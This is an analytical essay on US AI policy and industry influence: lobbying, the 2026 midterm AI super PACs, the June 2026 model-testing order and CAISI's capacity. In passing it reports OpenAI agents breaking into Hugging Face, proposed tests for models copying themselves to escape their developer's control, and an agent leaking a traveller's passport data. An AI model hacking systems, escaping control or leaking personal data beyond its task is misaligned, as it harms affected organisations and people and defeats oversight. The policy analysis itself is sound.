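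Disclosures can also miss lobbying by executives. A company normally has to register if it employs someone who spends at least 20 percent of their time on lobbying, and it must then report the cost of its executives' lobbying as well. In early 2020 Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary. The parent company then had no employee who met the 20 percent threshold, so it stopped reporting its executives' lobbying. Google's disclosed spending fell from $21.2 million in 2018 to $7.5 million in 2020, although it had also dismissed a dozen outside firms. Google says the arrangement is legal, but one legal expert told the Tech Transparency Project that it is not.

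Even when companies do report the time executives spend lobbying, they value it by pay, which can greatly understate how much it matters to Congress. The Tech Transparency Project estimated that a week of lobbying by Google's chief executive in 2022 would have added at least $4.3 million to the company's lobbying total. OpenAI paid Sam Altman a salary of about $76,000 in 2023, so a week of his time would have added about $1,500.

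Trade groups file their lobbying disclosures separately. Adam Kovacevich, who as Google's spokesman explained its decision to register in-house lobbyists in 2007, now runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, whose partners include OpenAI and Apple. He told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had done technology lobbying had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. Such rebranding may account for some of the growth reported in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, which found that 26 percent of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2020. Public Citizen also counted anyone who had lobbied on AI at least once, and by 2025 AI came up in bills on almost everything.

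Federal filings also exclude most lobbying of state governments, where legislators have written all the binding rules aimed at frontier models so far.

### Two AI networks in the 2026 elections

Since 2010 American companies have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, which may campaign for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with them. The platforms hardly ever did so. Facebook had an ordinary political action committee, which collects limited donations and passes them on to candidates. The committee spent $675,628 in the 2016 election cycle, none of it on independent campaigning, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Inc. PAC*. Some technology executives gave far more of their own money, but seldom because of rules for platforms.

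AI investors instead launched Leading the Future in August 2025, a network of super PACs that wants one light set of federal rules in place of state AI laws. They modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily against candidates the industry disliked. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the main donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network had an arm for Democrats, Think Big, an arm for Republicans, American Mission, and a non-profit that could run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

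Meta set up its own political committees. According to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to fight AI regulation in the states. Counting results in congressional races therefore misses much of what Meta was trying to do.

On the other side, Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter regulation. It was founded by Brad Carson, the critic of preemption, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Its fundraising body had raised $80 million by late summer, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that Anthropic gave this money in two donations, the second of $20 million in late July.

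The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published soon after the election. The figure for Public First's spending comes from the group itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of whom elected | 41 (with two races uncalled) | 10 |

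Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. According to The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records, relayed by HR NEWS, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) likewise report in Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in most general elections.

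Leading the Future did badly in the close races it entered. Together with an allied committee, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. (NDTV Profit puts the spending at $4.1 million.) TechCrunch, cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, also counts two House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, who lost after receiving more than $500,000 in support. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom the network had helped in his primary, kept his seat.

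The best-known contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress. He blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, and their money may have caused it. But the AI groups supporting him spent more. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, while Earle puts spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups at $10 million. The race therefore does not show that the side with more AI money wins.

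Leading the Future may have hoped to scare other legislators as much as to defeat Bores. If so, the results probably undid much of the effect. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had also written ambitious state AI bills, won House seats with Public First's help. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

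Public opinion had also changed. In 2015, voters in both parties liked technology companies, but in NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Money is most useful on issues that voters ignore, and voters were now paying attention to AI.

### What a divided industry does to the capture argument

Public First outspent Leading the Future in the 2026 elections, so opponents of AI regulation did not have all the money. The spending contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". It also doesn't fit the simplest argument about regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee because the industry wants no rules, its critics have little money, and politicians follow the money.

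The industry was also divided in the platform era. Google's rivals, including Microsoft, pressed regulators to act against it, while telecoms and media companies lobbied against it on other issues. The FTC still closed its search case against Google without an order. Divisions within an industry may make it politically easier for officials to regulate, but they do not force them to.

Money on both sides doesn't settle the matter, partly because equal spending favors the status quo. Opponents of a law have the easier task, since they need to stop a bill only once. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made this point after the election: "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

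The two networks also agree on a great deal. Both want American AI development to continue, and both get much of their funding from people who grew rich from technology. Neither represents voters who want to stop data centre construction, although 43 cities voted to restrict it in November. A legislator who hears mainly from the two networks could be choosing between two policies that frontier developers find acceptable.

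Regulation can also result from capture, if a company persuades officials to adopt rules that burden its competitors more than itself. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of this. Nobody can tell a company's motive from its donations, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would give money to the same candidates as one that wanted to hold back its rivals.

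Candidates do not always deliver what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. It also supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026)), and he co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which includes permanent preemption of state laws. His case looks more like capture, but he had worked on AI policy for years before Leading the Future existed, so it more likely backed him because of his views than changed them.

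The two networks were also small compared with the election spending of Elon Musk, who owns the frontier developer xAI. NDTV Profit puts his spending at more than $445 million. Musk has many other interests, so little of that sum can be attributed to AI policy. But it could still influence a politician deciding whether to regulate xAI, whatever Musk meant it for.

### From Google employees to technology investors

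Google's links with the Obama White House were close by the standards of the time. Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, campaigned for Obama in 2008 and advised him on science policy. Andrew McLaughlin, who had run Google's global public policy, became the administration's deputy chief technology officer in June 2009. Megan Smith, a Google vice-president, became US chief technology officer in 2014. One of Google's lobbying firms belonged to Anthony Podesta, whose brother John was among Obama's top advisers (Los Angeles Times, 2008).

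Obama's ethics pledge restricted appointees' dealings with their former employers, and in 2010 the White House reprimanded McLaughlin for emailing former Google colleagues about policy. A watchdog group had requested his emails after Google Buzz made some of his contacts public. Trump revoked Biden's version of the pledge on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and did not replace it at the time.

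Trump has relied more on investors. His first AI and cryptocurrency adviser, David Sacks, co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and kept his position at the firm while working part-time for the White House. Sacks was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, and in a December 2025 order Trump told him to help draft legislation to preempt state AI laws. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so the White House issued waivers for him. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still had hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. He had left the advisory post before the May 2026 dispute over the testing order.

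Other officials came from similar jobs. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose founders later financed Leading the Future. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to frontier developers. Musk ran Trump's cost-cutting programme for the first few months of 2025.

These investors' interests differed from those of Google's former staff. Someone leaving Google might favour Google, but an investor with stakes across the industry gains from whatever raises the value of AI companies in general. The investor's conflict of interest is therefore broader, but less likely to lead to favouring one company over another. Neither kind of tie proves that an official acted from self-interest. Investors who think regulation destroys value may have believed it long before they took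 government jobs, and Trump presumably chose them partly for that reason.

People sympathetic to regulation have moved between government and industry too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the body now called CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Influence sometimes runs from the White House to the companies. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance had pressed its directors. Obama is not known to have done anything like this for Google. The episode does not show whether Nvidia has had similar influence over decisions on chip sales.

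### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force

When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, he named four leaders, whom Crowell & Moring list by office. Two of them have technology careers behind them:

- *Jay Clayton*, director of national intelligence. He was a corporate lawyer, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term.
- *Andrew Ferguson*, chairman of the FTC. He has spent most of his career in government, including as solicitor general of Virginia.
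- *Emil Michael*, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He was a senior executive at Uber until 2017.
- *Scott Kupor*, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service. He was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz.

Kupor's position is the most awkward, because he is helping to write a report on the risks of AI while the founders of his old firm have spent tens of millions of dollars on electing people who want to regulate AI lightly. The task force has been told to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, but none of its four leaders comes from such a group.

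The careers of the task force's leaders do not reliably predict leniency towards every AI company. Ferguson is investigating several of the companies that the task force will consult. Michael, a former technology executive, was one of the Pentagon's main voices in its dispute with Anthropic and has been among the administration's harshest critics of that company. The task force's report, due in early February 2027, will be better evidence of its approach to the industry than its leaders' biographies.

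### The signing that Trump called off

Influence was easiest to observe on 21 May 2026, when Trump postponed signing the order on voluntary model testing. The White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony.

Those facts are public, and so is the reason Trump gave, which was America's lead over China. It is less certain that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied him overnight and changed his mind. Lennett writes that Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted", but the press accounts of these conversations rest on unnamed sources, and no public record shows what each man said. Trump may also have had doubts of his own, since he had been giving the same reason for more than a year.

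Lobbying filings could not resolve this. Meta has to disclose that it contacted the White House and on which issues, but not who called whom or when. Sacks had left his advisory post by then and would have had to file only if a client was paying him to lobby. Obama's White House published visitor logs, which let reporters count Schmidt's visits in 2009, but the logs did not cover phone calls.

If the reports are right, three of the best-connected men in the industry all opposed the order. Their access to the president won them a 12-day delay and perhaps the shorter period of early access in the final version. It did not stop Trump from signing the order on 2 June, which set up a government testing scheme. The order also bans mandatory licensing, but the three men did not win that ban, because it was already in the May draft.

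## What did Facebook and OpenAI want when they asked to be regulated?

Mark Zuckerberg publicly asked governments to regulate Facebook seven years before he reportedly lobbied Trump against the testing order. Sam Altman made a similar request on behalf of OpenAI in 2023. Neither man got the federal law he described. A company risks little by asking for regulation when Congress is unlikely to act, so the companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence of what they wanted.

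### Zuckerberg's four ideas

On 30 March 2019, Zuckerberg (2019), in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, asked for new rules in four areas:

- *Harmful content.* Outside bodies could set standards, and every major service would report quarterly on how well it removed such material.
- *Elections.* Common standards would identify political advertisers, and the law would cover divisive issues as well as candidates.
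- *Privacy.* More countries, including the United States, would adopt rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with penalties for companies that broke them.
- *Data portability.* People could move their data from one service to another.

Facebook already did much of this. Zuckerberg pointed out that it published reports on the content it removed, checked the identity of political advertisers in many countries and backed a common format for transferring data. It also had to obey the GDPR in Europe. He did not ask for limits on acquisitions or a right for people to sue over what Facebook showed them.

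Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, linked Zuckerberg's appeal for regulation to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the GDPR. Facebook also faced newer pressures. Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed breaking up the company on 8 March, and a week later a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. The FTC was investigating the company, and California's privacy act was due to take effect in nine months. By then Facebook could expect some regulation whatever it said, but the kind was still undecided. Zuckerberg wanted a common framework rather than "regulation that varies significantly by country and state".

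Before it asked for regulation, Facebook had already reduced its exposure to European privacy law. In 2018 it moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America away from its Irish subsidiary, which put those users beyond the GDPR's reach. The company said it would offer everyone the same privacy controls, but these users could not enforce them under European law.

Facebook's record on the other subjects is mixed. It endorsed the Honest Ads Act, a bill to make online political advertising more transparent, in April 2018, and in December 2019 it released a tool for moving photos to Google's service. But in 2021 trade groups it belonged to opposed a package of House antitrust bills, one of which would have required the largest platforms to offer data portability. In March 2021 Zuckerberg suggested that Congress make Section 230 immunity depend on having adequate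 systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook had such systems and many smaller services did not, although he said the standard could vary with a platform's size. Since 2023 its parent company, Meta, has also campaigned for laws that would make app stores get parents' consent before a child downloads an app, which would leave most of the work to Apple and Google.

### Altman's licensing agency

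Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by saying that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" (Carlton and Neikrie, *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*, 2023). Carlton and Neikrie, who campaign for social media reform, found the hearing encouraging but warned that public support for regulating platforms had often led to nothing.

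In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Developers would also test these models before release and publish the results. The difference between the two requirements matters because a regulator can refuse a licence, whereas under registration officials may only learn that a model exists.

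He was firmer when Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do. He said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In a transcript on Hygo News, he also proposes requiring models to pass specific tests before deployment, for instance on whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and having independent experts audit compliance.

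Altman's request went further than Zuckerberg's and came much earlier in his company's life. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months before and had faced no scandal comparable to Cambridge Analytica. This is some evidence that he meant it. But eight days after his request, he told an audience in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI law being drafted there, a threat he soon withdrew. In June, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to make that law less demanding.

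### OpenAI changes its position

California's SB 1047 included some of what Altman had described, such as outside audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical and biological risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation.

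That is a reasonable argument, since states have little access to classified information about weapons. But if it was OpenAI's main objection, the company should have been pressing for an equivalent federal law. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, on backing for the federal testing institute, access to research resources and AI education. None would have required a developer to get a licence or pass a test. Kwon did not mention the framework for federal licensing that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published almost a year earlier.

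In March 2025, the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), who runs the company's global affairs, proposed that developers work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had already vetoed it. He also argued that state laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Google's submission also asked for preemption, according to TechTarget.

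On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before models are released would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025) describes the remark more broadly, as a rejection of requiring developers to vet their own systems before release. Even on the narrower account Altman had reversed himself, because the licensing he had earlier supported is a form of prior approval. Senator Maria Cantwell then asked whether the industry needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025).

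With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI turned to the states in 2026. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes this as a backup plan, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts the common parts. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models, and supported preempting state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed. The following month, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) urged states to keep to a few shared elements and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

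OpenAI made its strongest request for regulation since 2023 on 9 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He wanted Congress to require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misbehaviour and to notify any organisation whose systems a model broke into.

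Lehane said OpenAI had adopted safety evaluations that its own Astra model must pass before deployment, but he did not propose making them law. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) overstates the request by reporting that it also included mandatory evaluations of this kind. Lehane did want governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them. He did not repeat Altman's call for a licensing agency.

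Lehane also did not name a specific federal bill, although Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks earlier, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). He did endorse four California bills, but the legislature had already passed them all, and Newsom signed two the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

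Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but Stanciuc writes that the company originally opposed it.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has been more consistent, though it has changed its mind about particular bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July 2023 that powerful new models should have to be tested and audited. A year later the company asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, mainly by removing the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. The legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and on 21 August 2024, the date of OpenAI's letter opposing the bill, Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits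 probably outweighed its costs.

In 2025 Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Its co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act as too broad, but the company supported the version that became law. In 2026 it backed SB 315 and opposed the Illinois liability shield.

In July 2026, AI industry employees wrote a letter calling attention to the pace of AI development. The letter is better evidence of what people inside the industry believe than of what their employers want from Congress, since staff do not decide which bills a company supports. But they can have some effect, as OpenAI's employees did when they objected to Greg Brockman's political donations.

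### Three explanations and what they predict

A company might ask for regulation because it is sincerely worried about its technology. It might also expect some regulation and want rules that suit it, or at least the same rules everywhere. Or it might want rules that burden its rivals more than itself. For each motive, the table shows what a frontier developer with that motive alone would do about four state bills, followed by what the two companies did.

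| Bill | Sincere concern | Favourable or uniform rules | Raising rivals' costs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Support | Oppose | Support | Opposed | Cautious support after amendments |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Support | Oppose, or accept once it looks likely to pass | Support | Opposed at first | Supported |
| SB 3444 (Illinois liability shield, 2026) | Oppose | Support | No clear prediction | Supported | Opposed |
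| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Support | Support, because it resembles other states' laws | Support | Supported | Supported |

SB 1047 is classed as a bill that would raise rivals' costs because critics expected it to be hardest on developers of open-weight models, such as Meta. All three explanations predict that OpenAI would support SB 315, so that bill doesn't help us choose between them, but OpenAI's support did surprise its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticised the company, told Politico he was pleased that OpenAI had endorsed mandatory audits.

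OpenAI's positions on all four bills are consistent with wanting favourable or uniform rules. A defender could say that a company worried about AI's dangers may still oppose a badly drafted bill, and that OpenAI changed its position as its models became more dangerous. Lehane said OpenAI endorsed the California bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. But the danger and the political pressure for regulation both increased in summer 2026, so either could explain the change.

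The year 2025 is a better test, because models were improving while Washington was turning against regulation. If concern about danger had determined OpenAI's position, it should have asked for at least as much regulation as in 2023. Instead it asked for voluntary cooperation and protection from state law. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the mood, which seems right. The change shows that concern did not decide the company's policy once supporting regulation became a political liability, but Altman may still have been sincere in 2023.

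Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would protect their dominance and burden smaller competitors, NDTV reports. OpenAI's September proposal is evidence against this, because Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to spare start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed using safety rules to restrict open-weight models in general. OpenAI could still be trying to burden other large developers, such as Meta and xAI, if they would have to change more than OpenAI to comply.

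Anthropic is harder to judge, because its positions on the four bills fit both sincere concern and a wish to raise rivals' costs. Amodei's June 2026 proposal to let the government block unsafe releases points more towards sincere concern, because officials could use that power against Anthropic as easily as against its competitors, and the Trump administration was already hostile to the company. But Anthropic also protected its own interests when it tried to remove early enforcement from SB 1047.

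Facebook's wish for favourable rules explains most of the 2019 article, and its campaign to regulate app stores looks like an attempt to shift costs to other companies. The GDPR, which Zuckerberg held up as a model, favoured large companies in at least one market. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that soon after it took effect, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent, and the market became more concentrated. But this does not prove that Facebook supported the law because it would favour large companies.

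The government did much more to meet OpenAI's request for lighter rules than its earlier request for strict ones. After Altman asked for licensing in 2023, Biden imposed only a duty to report, and Congress imposed nothing. After OpenAI asked for voluntary testing and preemption in 2025, the Trump administration kept testing voluntary and campaigned for preemption. This could be deference, though officials may well have wanted voluntary testing and preemption anyway.

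## Does the government understand AI better than it understood platforms?

A small office in the Commerce Department was already testing OpenAI's models when the company offered in 2025 to cooperate voluntarily with the government. In the platform era, no federal office tested search engines or social networks before their release, and few officials would have known how to test them.

### What Washington lacked

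Congress once had its own technical experts. From 1974 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), overseen by a board split evenly between the two parties, studied questions from congressional committees. It published about 750 reports, including one in 1994 on privacy and security in computer networks. Republicans won Congress that November and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own budget too. They stopped funding the office, which had cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995.

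The OTA closed before Google existed, so its closure was not a favour to the platforms. But Congress never repealed the law that created the office, and throughout the platform era it chose not to reopen it, though it could have done so at any time by funding it.

The FTC had plenty of lawyers and economists but hardly any technologists. It named its first chief technologist, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, in November 2010, when Facebook already had more than 500 million users. In 2019 the agency's chairman told Congress that it employed only five full-time technologists. Outsiders sometimes had to find the problems. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, published the evidence of Google's Safari tracking six months before the FTC announced its settlement.

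Ignorance explains less of the government's record on platforms than people often claim, though. The FTC's competition lawyers understood Google's search business well enough to recommend a lawsuit, but the commissioners closed the case. More expertise would probably have helped most with privacy, where the conduct was hidden in code.

### From a reporting duty to a testing institute

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was meant to give officials advance notice of new AI models. Its main threshold was 10^26 training operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the best-known model, at about a fifth of the threshold.

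In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An advantage of this kind of threshold is that developers can work out before training whether it applies. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts computing power as a first screen but not as a definition of risk. More efficient methods let developers get the same abilities with less computing power, and additional training that uses little computing power can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold.

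The Biden administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published the results after the companies had released the models.

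In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He said its standards would no longer limit innovators, although they had always been voluntary. The testing continued, and that September OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The episode shows that a competent tester can be useful without legal power, at least when a company has every reason to want the flaw fixed.

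### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026). If each employee cost $300,000 including overheads, that budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its larger budget has given the British government knowledge of AI, but the institute, like CAISI, cannot block a release.

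The American office has also been badly run. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, Associated Press reports, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. After Trump's September order on terminology, officials renamed the office yet again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (The older name, CAISI, is used here throughout.)

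Control of the office has been moving towards the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the office's senior officials there, to report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might bring the testers more money and attention, but it might also make it harder for them to report findings the president does not want to hear.

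Congress could make the office's position more secure. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the office into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

Recruitment elsewhere has been slow. The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technical staff into government. By June it had taken on ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

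There are also limits to what any tester knows how to measure. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older tests looked only at the final result, so they would pass an agent that booked the right flight but sent the traveller's passport details to a stranger along the way.

### The order of June 2026, step by step

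The order that Trump signed on 2 June brought in agencies with far more money and technical staff than CAISI. Its text, published by the White House, sets out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. It includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
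2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials have to protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

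The 30 days end when a model is released to partners, so officials might have it for considerably longer than that before the public does. But no one approves or rejects a model at any step, and the order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly.

It also doesn't mention CAISI. The commerce secretary is only to be consulted, through the director of NIST, although CAISI had been testing frontier models for almost two years. The NSA is a sensible choice for a cyber benchmark because it knows a great deal about hacking. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking, even though the Action Plan had told CAISI to examine biological and chemical risks too.

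The administration wavered on how strictly to review frontier models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary and reportedly allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* presents the final 30-day period as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation.

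David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump to delay the signing in May (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that he called the shorter review period a "game changer" because companies could fit the review in alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He also wrote that the scheme was meant only for models with a real jump in cyber abilities, not for every new version. A review that never delays a release can still help defenders prepare, but it can hardly restrain a developer.

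The clause against licensing limits only how officials may read the order's testing section, so it is narrower than people on both sides suggest. Congress can still create a licence, and another clause preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. When the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models ten days later, it went against the spirit of the order but probably didn't violate its text.

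According to an article in Just Security, courts would have blocked any licensing scheme that wasn't authorized by statute. Trump has not asked Congress for such a statute, and that omission is therefore better evidence of deference than the order's voluntary wording.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the order's 1 August deadline for designing the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when it would start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that relays Axios. The White House had still published nothing by 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

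Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But a White House official told Axios that even unclassified parts might not be released, so security needs do not fully explain the secrecy. De Mooy points to export controls as an alternative, where for decades officials published the thresholds, such as an encryption product's key length, and kept their assessment methods classified.

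Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, De Mooy writes, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The OTA, by contrast, wrote reports for Congress that the public could also read. The government now has better technical knowledge of AI than it ever had of platforms, but much of it is held by agencies that do not share it, so it is of little help to legislators drafting bills on frontier models.

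### Did testing change any release?

Five developers have agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among them. An agreement to share models does not show whether testing has ever held one back. The clearest public evidence on that question is the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June 2026, but at the government's request it gave the model to a small group of partners instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch, so the request delayed OpenAI by about 12 days.

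Accounts differ on how much control officials had in the meantime. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which would leave the company to decide who got access. But McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report by The Information that Altman told his staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer", which would give the government that decision.

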